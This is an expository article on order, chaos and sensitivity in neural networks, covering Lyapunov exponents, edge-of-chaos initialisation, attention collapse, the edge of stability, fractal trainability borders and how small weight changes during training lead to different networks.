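# Order, chaos and sensitivity in trained neural networks, and what they imply for predictable behaviour

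## What order, chaos and sensitivity mean for a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps in a row, with numerical settings that a computer adjusts on examples until the outputs are right. Because each step acts on the result of the previous one, a small difference at the start can shrink or grow as it passes through the network. The terms for this come from dynamical-systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens to a state when one applies a rule to it repeatedly. Order means that small differences die out, and sensitivity means that they grow. Chaos is a narrower concept than sensitivity and only partly fits neural networks. These properties affect how far anyone can predict what a network will do.

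### Networks and language models

The simplest deep network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, which are adjusted during training, then shifts the results and applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to each one. A common choice is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without the activation function, the layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication and shift, and a given difference between two inputs would grow or shrink by the same factor wherever the inputs lay.

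Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary.

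The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Before this step, the program can divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If there are only two tokens, with logits 5 and 4, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. The program draws the next token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most likely token.

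The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, which here is 1. If every logit moves by less than half the margin, the top token still has the highest logit, so greedy decoding still chooses it.

### How fast a small difference grows

A map is a rule that turns one state into the next. Its Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output changes when each input changes slightly. If two states lie very close together, multiplying the difference between them by the Jacobian gives the difference one step later. A Jacobian usually stretches some directions and shrinks others, and its largest singular value is the largest factor by which it stretches any direction.

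Over several steps the Jacobians multiply. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, apply this to layers: the Jacobian of one layer combines its weights with the slopes of the activation function at the given input, and the Jacobian of the network is the product over all layers. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent over n steps is then

λ = (1/n) · ln σ₁(Jₙ ⋯ J₂ J₁)

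where J₁ to Jₙ are the Jacobians of the successive steps and σ₁ is the largest singular value of their product. It is the average logarithmic growth rate per step of a very small difference in the worst direction. A positive exponent means growth and a negative one means shrinkage.

To calculate the exponent, the layers have to be combined before the stretching is measured. Suppose one layer doubles differences along direction A and halves them along direction B, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest singular value of 2, but together they leave every difference unchanged, so the exponent is zero. Strong stretching in single layers accumulates only if the stretched directions of successive layers align.

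Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives the rule of thumb that a difference of size δ grows to size one after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. With a starting difference of 10⁻⁶ and an exponent λ of 0.5 per step, that takes 13.8/0.5, or about 28 steps. Starting a thousand times smaller, at 10⁻⁹, adds only about 14 steps, and so does each further thousandfold reduction, which is why better measurement helps so little against exponential growth. Twenty-eight steps would span the full depth of a medium-sized transformer if each step is a layer, or a sentence or two of text if each step is a token.

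The formula holds only while the difference stays tiny. This matters for text because the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token. A map can have a derivative of zero almost everywhere and still respond abruptly to a change of modest size. Greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit, is an example. When one token is clearly ahead, the derivative of the choice is zero because a small enough change to the logits doesn't alter it, but a change large enough to overturn the margin swaps one token for another.

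### Single trajectories and their statistics

The standard illustration of sensitivity comes from weather forecasting. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) solved three equations for a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top. The equations contain no randomness, but their solution circled one steady state for a while, then another, and kept switching between the two at irregular intervals. Lorenz showed that in a bounded system of this type, motion that never settles into repetition is ordinarily unstable, so two states too similar to tell apart can develop into very different ones. Because weather observations always contain errors, precise forecasts of the distant future are impossible. Lorenz did not establish how far ahead that limit lies, and wrote that for the real atmosphere it could be "a few days or a few centuries".

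The same paper observes that the statistics of turbulent flow are often regular even though the details are not. Brayshaw (2018), in *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*, uses Lorenz's equations to illustrate both the irregular details and the regular statistics. In one example, someone measures two of the three variables with an error of one unit each and wants to predict their values a little later. Some of the trajectories that fit the measurements end up circling one steady state and some the other, and the error grows to about 30 units. From other starting points, it grows much less over short periods. Predicting weather means predicting a single trajectory, while predicting climate means predicting how often the system visits each range of values. When Brayshaw adds a constant push to the equations, those frequencies shift visibly, and a forecaster might be able to predict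 that shift without being able to follow any one trajectory.

The same distinction applies to language models. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly in 70% of independent runs. Nobody can say whether the next answer will be correct, but in about 95% of batches of 1,000 runs, the share of correct answers will be within about three percentage points of 70%. This prediction holds only under the same conditions. A different kind of question can change the 70% rate itself, much as the constant push changed the frequencies in Brayshaw's example.

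### Depth, training and generation as maps

Small differences can grow in three processes, and Farid writes each of them as a map with a state and a step.

In depth, the state x is the set of residual-stream vectors, one per token, and a step is one layer:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here fₗ(xₗ) is the output that layer l adds. In training, the state θ is the full list of weights, which can run to billions of numbers, and a step is one update. In its plainest form, gradient descent, the update is

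θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The loss L measures the network's error on training examples, ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size, or learning rate. In generation, the state s is the whole text so far, and a step appends one token y:

sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁)

The three maps are nested. Generating each token takes a complete pass through the layers, and each training update changes the map that the layers apply, though the weights stay fixed during generation. A difference that starts in one process can therefore appear in another. For example, a tiny change in an early layer may change which token is chosen, and all later text then builds on that token.

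### Where the word "chaos" applies

Lorenz did not use the word "chaos" in 1963, as Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* points out. Hunt and Ott (2015), in *Defining Chaos*, find no generally accepted, broadly applicable definition of it. One well-known proposal, by the mathematician Robert Devaney, requires sensitivity, repeating orbits arbitrarily close to every state, and a single trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to every state. Hunt and Ott object that, among systems under an outside influence that never repeats, this definition excludes some that most researchers would call chaotic. For a set of states that attracts its surroundings, they consider it good enough in practice to require that the set be bounded and have a positive Lyapunov exponent. This is the long-run exponent, the limit of the finite-time exponent as the number of steps goes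 to infinity.

Bounded motion and the long-run limit are both necessary conditions. The rule "double the number" has an exponent of ln 2, about 0.69, at every point and drives any two starting numbers apart, but its behaviour is simple because the numbers just head towards infinity. Separating trajectories have to fold back among each other only when the motion stays bounded. The long-run limit rules out a burst of growth that later dies away. Even with the limit, the sign of the exponent does not always indicate whether a map is sensitive. *Lyapunov exponents, sensitivity, and stability for non-autonomous discrete systems* (2016) recounts an example of a map that is not sensitive at a point with a positive exponent, and another that is sensitive at a point with a negative one. This can happen because derivatives describe a map only in a small neighbourhood, and the size of that neighbourhood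 may differ from step to step.

Depth does not meet the criterion, because a network has a finite number of layers, between 6 and about 100 according to Farid, and so has no long-run behaviour. Each layer also has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. That alone would not disqualify it, since Hunt and Ott propose a definition, based on a quantity they call expansion entropy, that covers systems with changing rules. Storm and colleagues note that, by a theorem, the exponent approaches the same value for every input as depth goes to infinity. At finite depth it varies with the input, so the same network can magnify small differences around one image and suppress them around another. Researchers use the terms "ordered phase", "chaotic phase" and "edge of chaos" (the boundary between the two) for idealised random networks, in which the limit exists.

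A simplified version of training does qualify as chaotic. Farid considers gradient descent on a single weight u with the loss L(u) = (u² − 1)²/4, which has two equally good solutions, −1 and 1. With a step size below 1, a weight that starts near a solution settles there. Above 1, it overshoots and oscillates, and the period of the oscillation doubles repeatedly as the step size rises. Near 1.6, the weight jumps irregularly between positive and negative values. The update rule never changes, the weight stays bounded, and the process can run indefinitely. Real training usually draws a new random batch of examples for each update, varies the step size on a schedule, and then stops, so it is safe to call it sensitive, but calling it chaotic needs further argument.

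Text generation is the most contested case. At a temperature above zero, the program draws tokens at random, so two runs from the same prompt will diverge even if the model doesn't amplify small differences. The state also grows by a token at each step, so a run never returns exactly to an earlier state. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, and Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) argue in *Chaos in reason* that a language model run this way shows the signs of chaos, because nearby starting points separate while normalisation steps inside the transformer keep the motion bounded. Their measurements give less support for calling this chaos in the strict sense. After a tiny change to the prompt's vectors, the original and altered runs typically produced identical tokens for some time, then diverged abruptly once one token differed. Smooth exponential growth fitted this pattern poorly, and Jaca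 and colleagues concede that they cannot robustly estimate an overall exponent because tokens are discrete. They rely instead on the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated before the runs first differ.

Lorenz recognised that a computer storing numbers with a fixed number of digits has finitely many states, so any bounded solution it computes must eventually repeat. He set this aside because there are far more possible states than steps anyone would compute. Greedy decoding over a fixed-length window also has finitely many states, but his reasoning is weaker there because, in Farid's experiments with GPT-2, an early language model, some greedy runs fall into loops and repeat the same phrase.

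### Two practical questions

A test measures a network's performance on a sample of inputs, often with only one run per input. The sensitivity of single outputs is not enough to tell whether the score will hold for other inputs and runs, because the score is a statistic over many outputs. The average can be stable even when individual answers are erratic. It can also change greatly on a different kind of input, even if the network's answers are perfectly repeatable.

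Testing small changes to an input one by one cannot show that all of them are harmless, because there are far too many to try. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, making each pixel either slightly lighter or slightly darker gives 2⁷⁸⁴ variants, a number with more than 230 digits. A tester can try a sample and accept the risk of missing a harmful variant, or look for a mathematical proof that covers them all. Such a proof needs a limit on how much the network can stretch a difference of a given finite size. A Lyapunov exponent does not supply that limit, because it describes only vanishingly small differences around one input.

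## Order and chaos in networks before training

A neural network starts training with random weights. At that point, whether it magnifies or suppresses small differences between inputs depends only on its architecture and the size of those weights. For very wide networks, two short formulas are enough to work out which it does. They also explain why some deep networks train successfully while others that differ only in their starting weights fail.

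### From recurrent networks to deep networks

The approach comes from physics. In *Chaos in random neural networks* (1988), Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers analysed a recurrent network, in which many neurons repeatedly feed their outputs back to one another through the same random connections. If the connections are weak, activity dies out. Above a critical strength, the activity never settles and nearby states move apart, so the network is chaotic in the strict sense.

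In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) applied similar mathematics to deep networks, with layers in place of time steps. They call the result "transient chaos" because the process stops at the last layer.

### The growth factor

Take a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives the outputs of all N neurons in the layer before. Let zⱼ be the number at neuron j before the activation function φ acts on it. The next layer is then

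zᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ⁽ˡ⁾) + bᵢ

The program draws each weight Wᵢⱼ from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias bᵢ from one with variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the sum about the same size at any width. By convention, "weight variance" means σ_w².

Each z is a sum of many independent random terms, so the values across a wide layer also follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. A single number, their variance q, describes that distribution completely. Mean-field theory replaces every average over the neurons of a layer with its expected value, which is exact when the layer is infinitely wide. This gives the variance map

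qₗ₊₁ = σ_w² E[φ(√qₗ ζ)²] + σ_b²

where ζ is a standard Gaussian variable and E is the average over it. In tanh networks, Poole and colleagues found that q usually comes close to a fixed value, q*, within about four layers.

Now send in a second input that differs from the first by a small amount δⱼ at each neuron. The activation function turns this into a difference of about φ′(zⱼ)δⱼ, where φ′ is its slope. Both inputs pass through the same weights and biases, so the biases cancel, and the mean squared difference in the next layer is σ_w² times the average of φ′(zⱼ)²δⱼ². In a very wide network the slopes and the differences are independent, so the average splits into a product. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared distance between the inputs by the growth factor

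χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²]

Larger weights raise χ₁ by stretching differences directly, but they also lower it by pushing more neurons onto the flat ends of tanh, where the slope is close to zero.

Because χ₁ applies to the squared distance, the distance itself changes by a factor of √χ₁ per layer, and its exponent per layer is ½ ln χ₁. For a tanh network with 50 layers and a bias variance of 0.05, the formulas give:

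| Growth factor χ₁ | Weight variance σ_w² | Exponent per layer | Squared distance after 50 layers | Distance after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 1.4 | −0.053 | × 0.005 | × 0.07 |
| 1 | about 1.8 | 0 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.1 | about 2.3 | +0.048 | × 117 | × 11 |

A network is in the ordered phase if its growth factor χ₁ is below 1 and in the chaotic phase if it is above 1. On a chart of weight variance against bias variance, the settings with χ₁ = 1 form a line called the edge of chaos. For tanh networks, this line starts at a weight variance of 1 with no biases and moves to larger weight variances as the bias variance grows, because adding the same biases to both inputs makes them more alike.

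In the chaotic phase, the distance between two inputs eventually levels off because tanh keeps every output between −1 and 1. The larger the weights, the less alike the two inputs are at that point. Poole and colleagues illustrated both phases by sending a circle of inputs through random networks. The circle contracted towards a point in the ordered phase and became a tangled curve in the chaotic phase, with curvature that grew exponentially with depth. They also proved that no shallow network can efficiently compute the functions that deep networks in this phase typically compute, so some stretching is useful.

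### Why ReLU behaves differently

ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. On average, half the neurons in a random layer have slope 1 and half have slope 0, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2 whatever the size of the signal.

In a ReLU network without biases, each layer multiplies both the signal's variance and the squared distance between two nearby inputs by σ_w²/2. Both stay constant when σ_w² = 2, a common choice known as He initialisation. With larger weights, both grow at the same rate, so the distance doesn't grow relative to the size of the inputs. With smaller weights, both shrink towards zero. ReLU therefore has a single critical point, whereas tanh has a critical line. The original theory for bounded activation functions doesn't cover ReLU because its variance map has no fixed point at some settings.

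At the critical point, only very small differences between inputs keep their size. ReLU layers still pull clearly different inputs together. According to formulas collected in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026), the gap between the correlation of two inputs and a perfect correlation of 1 approaches about 44/l² after l layers. At 50 layers the gap is roughly 0.02, even for inputs that started out unrelated. Tanh networks on the edge of chaos also compress large differences, but the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/l.

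### The depth at which training fails

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used the growth factor to predict how deep a network can be before training fails. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs shrinks exponentially. The number of layers over which the correlation gap falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, is

ξ = −1/ln χ₁

This depth scale is about 9.5 layers when χ₁ = 0.9 and about 100 when χ₁ = 0.99. The chaotic phase has its own depth scale, over which the correlation settles at its lower final value. The depth scale is infinite at the edge of chaos.

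They hypothesised that a network can learn only if information about its inputs reaches the last layer. They trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, where the correlation gap has shrunk about 400-fold. The limit for χ₁ = 0.9 would then be 57 layers, so the 50-layer network in the table should only just be trainable. The multiple of six remains unexplained, but the pattern did not depend noticeably on the data set or the training method. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (Liu and Theodorou, 2019) plots these results, and the deepest trainable networks in the plot have a weight variance near 1.75, almost exactly where χ₁ = 1 at that bias variance.

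The growth factor also controls the size of the gradient in each layer. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradient, works from the last layer to the first, using the same slopes and the transposes of the same weight matrices. The squared gradient is therefore multiplied by χ₁ at each layer. Over 240 layers, χ₁ = 0.9 would shrink it to about 10⁻¹¹ of its size at the output, leaving the early layers almost unable to learn. With χ₁ = 1.1, it would grow by a factor of nearly ten billion, making updates to the early layers far too large. Researchers had long known these problems as vanishing and exploding gradients. In random 240-layer networks with 300 neurons per layer, Schoenholz and colleagues measured the predicted exponential change over many orders of magnitude.

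The edge of chaos can also disappear. This happens with dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, because even two copies of the same input come out different. Switching off 1% of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. This rarely matters in practice. *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (2019) notes that, near criticality, the depth limits for ReLU networks with dropout exceed the depths of most networks in use.

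### Dynamical isometry

The growth factor is an average over directions, so even when it equals 1, some directions can grow much more than others. For example, a very wide network with 50 layers, Gaussian weights with σ_w² = 1 and no activation function leaves the mean squared length of a random difference unchanged. But according to random-matrix theory, it stretches the most sensitive direction by a factor of about 12. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures growth in that direction, is then (ln 12)/50, or about 0.05 per layer. That is as large as the average exponent at χ₁ = 1.1, even though this network is exactly at the edge of chaos.

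Dynamical isometry is the stricter condition that all singular values of the whole network's Jacobian are close to 1, so the network doesn't stretch or shrink small differences between inputs much in any direction. Jeffrey Pennington, Samuel Schoenholz and Surya Ganguli showed in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) that tanh networks can come close to it with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate vectors without changing their lengths. Networks with Gaussian weights cannot achieve it, and neither can ReLU networks, because each ReLU layer erases the differences at every neuron it sets to zero.

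### Residual connections and normalisation

With residual connections, a layer adds its output to the signal instead of replacing it, as in a transformer's residual stream. The signal grows in magnitude as outputs accumulate, so each new layer changes it by a smaller fraction. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, showed that the similarity of two inputs usually approaches its final value as a power of depth instead of exponentially. A typical residual network can stay near the edge of chaos for many layers, and its gradients do not vanish. But the best starting variances depend on depth, so a fixed rule such as He initialisation is not optimal. Their model left out convolutions and normalisation, which practical residual networks for images use.

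Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales a vector to a standard length. Many transformers apply it to a copy of the residual stream just before each layer (pre-LayerNorm). In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) calculated the effect of replacing this step with a tanh-like function, as some recent models do. In both designs the variance of the stream grows in proportion to depth. With LayerNorm, the growth factor at layer l then approaches 1 + c/l, where c depends on the weights. With a tanh-like function it approaches 1 + c/√l, which falls towards 1 more slowly.

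If c is 1 and these forms hold from the first layer, 50 layers multiply a squared difference by 51 with LayerNorm and by about 60,000 with the tanh-like function. A constant factor of 2 per layer would multiply it by about 10¹⁵. Pre-LayerNorm residual networks therefore count as critical at any weight variance, so a designer does not have to tune the variance precisely. Putting the normalisation after the addition loses this advantage and can make gradients vanish exponentially.

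Alekseev compared the calculation with measurements on an image transformer with 128 blocks of two layers each. In the middle and deep blocks, the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measurements. In training tests, models with a tanh-like function were more sensitive to depth and starting weights than models with LayerNorm.

### Conditions for attention

Attention can fail in ways that a fully connected network cannot. For each pair of tokens, an attention layer calculates a score from a "query" vector for one and a "key" vector for the other. It then uses a softmax to turn the scores into the weights of an average over tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, asked how similar the tokens of one text become as they pass through random layers. They set the variance of the scores to β² ln T for a text of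 T tokens, where β is the scale of the query and key weights, and found a sharp transition at

β_c = √(2 / (q(q − p)))

Here q is the mean of the squared entries in a token's vector, and p is the average overlap between the vectors of different tokens. For unrelated tokens of standard length, q is 1 and p is 0, so the critical value is √2. In a text of 1,024 tokens, that corresponds to scores with a standard deviation of about 3.7.

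Below the critical value, attention spreads almost evenly, so every token receives nearly the same average. The differences between the token vectors disappear, which is called rank collapse. Strong enough residual connections prevent it, and the strength required depends on the number of layers. Above the critical value, each token attends to only a few others, determined by the random weights, which is called entropy collapse. Residual connections do not help with this. A trainable transformer therefore needs query and key weights that are small enough and residual connections that are strong enough.

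To test these conditions, Giorlandino and Goldt trained a 60-layer version of BERT, an early language model, on simple children's stories. They tried two sets of starting values from each of the three predicted regions, and the models that started in the two collapse regions failed to train. The theory is exact only for infinitely long texts. For finite texts, the transition is gradual, and the predictions become less accurate above about half the critical value. Unlike BERT, which reads text in both directions, most text-generating models use only earlier tokens, and in those models rank collapse can affect tokens late in a long text but not the text as a whole.

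### Networks of finite width

Mean-field theory assumes infinitely many neurons per layer. With a finite number, the average over a layer fluctuates, so each layer multiplies the squared distance by a slightly random factor. Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared distance as a random walk whose average step per layer is

ln χ₁ + a₁/N

The number a₁ is negative. It is about −1.7 for tanh networks on the edge of chaos at a bias variance of 0.05.

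Fluctuations shrink distances in most networks. Suppose, for example, that each layer multiplies the squared distance by either 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean over many networks stays the same, but one step of each kind multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The distance therefore slowly falls in most networks, while a few with unusually many growth steps keep the mean constant. Keeping the distance constant in a typical network requires a mean growth factor slightly above 1. For tanh at this bias variance, that moves the edge of chaos to a weight variance about 8/N higher, or from 1.76 to 1.88 at width 64. In simulations, the shift matches the formula at widths of 256 and above, but is 13% larger than the formula predicts at width 64.

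The setting that keeps the mean over many networks constant moves in the opposite direction, towards smaller weights. This resolves a disagreement between earlier calculations of averages, which showed no shift at this order, and simulations of single networks, which showed one. The typical value is the relevant one for anyone training a single network.

Gradients follow the same random walk, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. In networks of width 64 on the mean-field edge of chaos, the squared gradient 96 layers below the output had a median of 0.08 times its value at the output and a mean of 1.6 times that value. On the corrected edge, the median was 0.83 times the output value. Within a single network, the change in distance between two inputs also varies from pair to pair. After 200 layers on the mean-field edge, the distance had shrunk for 93% of the input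 pairs. The choice of pair accounted for about 60% of the variation in the logarithm of the distance, and the choice of network accounted for the rest.

The size of the correction depends on depth relative to width. In a tanh network with 100 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer, the same formula reduces the typical squared distance by only about 4%, so the correction matters mainly in deep, narrow networks.

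Caesar built the correction into Crinit, a rule for choosing starting weights, and compared it with other rules by training 100 tanh networks on MNIST with each. The networks had width 64 and no residual connections or normalisation. With 32 layers, Crinit and the uncorrected edge of chaos both reached about 95% accuracy, compared with 94% for an older standard rule with a weight variance of 1 and no biases. With 96 layers, Crinit reached 90%, the uncorrected edge 89% and the older rule 71%. The one-point difference between Crinit and the uncorrected edge is within the statistical error.

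Most of the improvement over the older rule thus comes from two other choices that both edge-of-chaos versions share. They use a point on the critical line that limits how much the network compresses large differences, and they scale the first layer so that the signal starts at its steady size. A larger comparison at 32 layers, with 1,000 networks per rule, found no difference in accuracy with the width correction, but networks that used it reached a set accuracy in about 4% fewer training steps.

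### Random weights and learned behaviour

All these results describe random weights, and they are best at explaining whether training can start. In the experiments by Schoenholz and colleagues, the networks that trained reached 100% accuracy on their training examples, but they scored 98% on new MNIST digits and 55% on new CIFAR-10 photographs. The growth factor is the same for both data sets, so it cannot explain that gap. Starting weights can still influence the final result. Yang and Schoenholz used their theory to predict which starting variances would give residual networks the best test accuracy on MNIST, but their prediction ranks settings for one task and does not identify which images a trained network will get wrong.

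A wide random network also makes small input changes grow or shrink by about the same factor in nearly all directions. Suppose one small change moves a handwritten 3 towards an 8, and another of the same total size scatters specks across the image. Mean-field theory gives both the same growth factor, because the random weights contain no information about digits. A trained classifier has to respond to the first change and should ignore the second, so training has to make the growth of a change depend on its direction and on the input.

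## How small changes during training lead to different networks

A small difference between two copies of a network can grow from one training update to the next, much as a difference between two inputs can grow from layer to layer. Early in training, changing a single weight can lead a network to a different solution. The two solutions usually get about the same score, but they often give different answers to individual questions.

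### The edge of stability

Take a single weight at a distance u from a minimum, where the loss is ½λu². Here λ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope steepens away from the minimum, and not a Lyapunov exponent. The gradient is λu, so gradient descent with step size η gives

uₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)uₜ

Each training step multiplies both the weight's distance from the minimum and the difference between two copies of the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the curvature. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, this factor is 0.5, and the weight moves smoothly towards the minimum. With a curvature of 15, it is −0.5, so the weight overshoots but still gets closer each time. At a curvature of 20, the factor is −1 and the weight jumps back and forth forever. Above that, each jump is larger than the last. The limit is therefore a curvature of 2/η. Where the loss curves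 downwards, λ is negative and the factor exceeds 1, so differences grow however small the step size is.

The curvature of a network's loss varies with direction in weight space, and its largest value is called the sharpness. Classical theory guarantees that the loss will fall only while the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples for every update. The sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, while the loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. It is different from the edge of chaos, which concerns differences between inputs to a random network.

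The one-weight formula predicts ever larger jumps above 2/η, so something must hold the curvature back. Damian and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain this by a feedback between the jumps and the curvature. It reduces to two equations, one for the displacement q along the sharpest direction and one for the sharpness λ:

qₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ)qₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(α − c qₜ²)

The constant α is the rate at which training raises the sharpness when the weights do not oscillate, and c measures how strongly an oscillation lowers it. While λ is below 2/η, any oscillation dies away and the sharpness climbs. Once λ passes 2/η, the oscillation grows. When q² exceeds α/c, the sharpness starts to fall, and after it drops below 2/η the oscillation dies away again, so the sharpness keeps returning to 2/η. The single weight in the earlier example could become chaotic because it lacks this feedback,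 since the curvature at each of its two solutions is always 2.

Cohen and colleagues saw only indications of a similar regime when training with random batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the feedback argument to this kind of training.

### The border between training and failure

Farid trained a small transformer with 56 step sizes between 0.02 and 4 to examine how its behaviour changes as the step size rises. The model had one block and learned to predict sequences from a simple random process. Farid used full-batch gradient descent and repeated the sweep with three random seeds, each of which fixed the starting weights and the data.

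For each seed, training succeeded at 48 of the 56 step sizes. In these runs the sharpness ended between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/η, with a median of 1.07. At the smallest step sizes the loss alternated almost perfectly between rising and falling from one update to the next, but at larger ones the oscillation became irregular. At any moment, two to six directions had a curvature above 2/η, and the sharpest direction changed almost completely with each update, so the two-equation model is a simplification.

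In 26 of the runs, Farid also measured how fast a very small difference between two sets of weights would grow. In the most sensitive direction, the average growth factor per two updates ranged from 0.9998 to 1.019, close to the value of 1 at which a difference stays the same size. At the highest factor, a difference takes about 74 updates to double, but if that rate lasted for 1,000 updates, the difference would grow about 12,000-fold.

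For two of the three seeds, training alternated between success and failure at step sizes between about 1.5 and 2.5, so there was no clean upper limit. In one of these sweeps, training failed at 1.68 but succeeded at 2.47. For the third seed, training failed at every step size from 2.04 upwards.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024) had already mapped such a border in much finer detail in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*. The network had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons and 272 weights, and it trained on random data. Its two layers had separate step sizes. For each pair of step sizes on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, Sohl-Dickstein ran 500 or 1,000 updates from the same starting weights and recorded whether training converged. About 50 successive images then zoomed in on the border, each doubling the magnification. The border between success and failure stayed intricate over more than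 ten orders of magnitude, which makes it a fractal.

The same happened in all six versions of the experiment, including one with random batches, one with no activation function and one with a single training example. The fractal dimension of a border ranges from 1 if it is smooth to 2 if it fills the plane. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports that Sohl-Dickstein's values range from 1.17 to 1.98, and that text-generating transformers have fractal-like borders too.

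Fractal borders can arise without a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds a cosine ripple to simple loss functions. The border becomes fractal when the ripple is strong enough to make the loss non-convex, meaning it is no longer shaped like a single bowl.

Close to such a border, success with one step size is weak evidence that a slightly different one will also work. This matters in practice because, as Sohl-Dickstein notes, the best settings typically lie near the limit of stability. The problem disappears further from the border, and parts of the border itself are not fractal. For example, if the first layer barely learns, training reduces to linear regression, which has an exact and regular solution.

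### What changing one weight does

Even when training reliably succeeds, small differences can determine which network it produces. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Butterfly Effect* using a spawn-and-perturb procedure. They trained a network up to a chosen update, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both networks to the end with the same batches in the same order, the same random image distortions and deterministic calculations. Without the change to the weights, the two networks ended up identical, so any final difference between them was due to that change.

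To compare the final weights θ and θ′, they calculated the loss barrier:

barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

The number α runs from 0 to 1 and sets the proportions in which the two networks' weights are averaged. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst mixture has a loss of 1.1, the barrier is 1. A barrier near zero means that the networks lie in the same basin, where loss stays low along the straight line between them, while a large barrier means that they ended training in different basins.

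Most of the experiments trained ResNet-20, a small residual network for images, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Changing the weights at the start of training by 0.01% of their initial size reliably produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight on that scale was also enough, even though the total change was well below the noise that graphics processors normally introduce. Kwok and colleagues call this the butterfly effect.

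The effect fades quickly during training. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues made them after about 125 of 25,000 updates (0.5% of training). Halfway through, only changes of about 10% still produced a barrier. The direction of the change hardly mattered at the start, but later the networks tolerated random changes better than changes along the gradient of a batch. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial increase in step size both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the start.

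All the networks in these comparisons scored between 88% and 90% on new images. Kwok and colleagues tested whether the two networks in each pair had learned the same function with their neurons in a different order. They reordered the neurons to match the networks as closely as possible, but the barriers did not fall. A better matching method might still lower them, but the networks' internal representations also differed more after earlier and larger changes, which suggests that they had learned different things.

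Networks that have already trained on another task are far more stable. When a larger image network was trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories, and then on CIFAR-10, changes of up to 1% led to barriers that rounded to 0.00. The weights still moved apart, ending at a distance of 39.4 after a change of 0.001% and 40.4 after a change of 1%. Networks can therefore have different weights and still be in the same basin.

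However, more pre-training did not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million updates. On two tasks that require judging how two texts relate, the most heavily trained version had the largest barriers. Later versions of OLMo-1B, a text-generating model with a billion weights, also had higher barriers when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. An image transformer given an extra round of training had barriers about ten times as high as those of the same model without it. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pre-training can fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but did not test this.

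### Whether the growth is exponential

Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights of the two copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over the course of training, and that the curves for different sizes of change were almost indistinguishable. If training behaved like a linear system, the distance would grow exponentially, and a change a thousand times larger would leave the copies a thousand times further apart.

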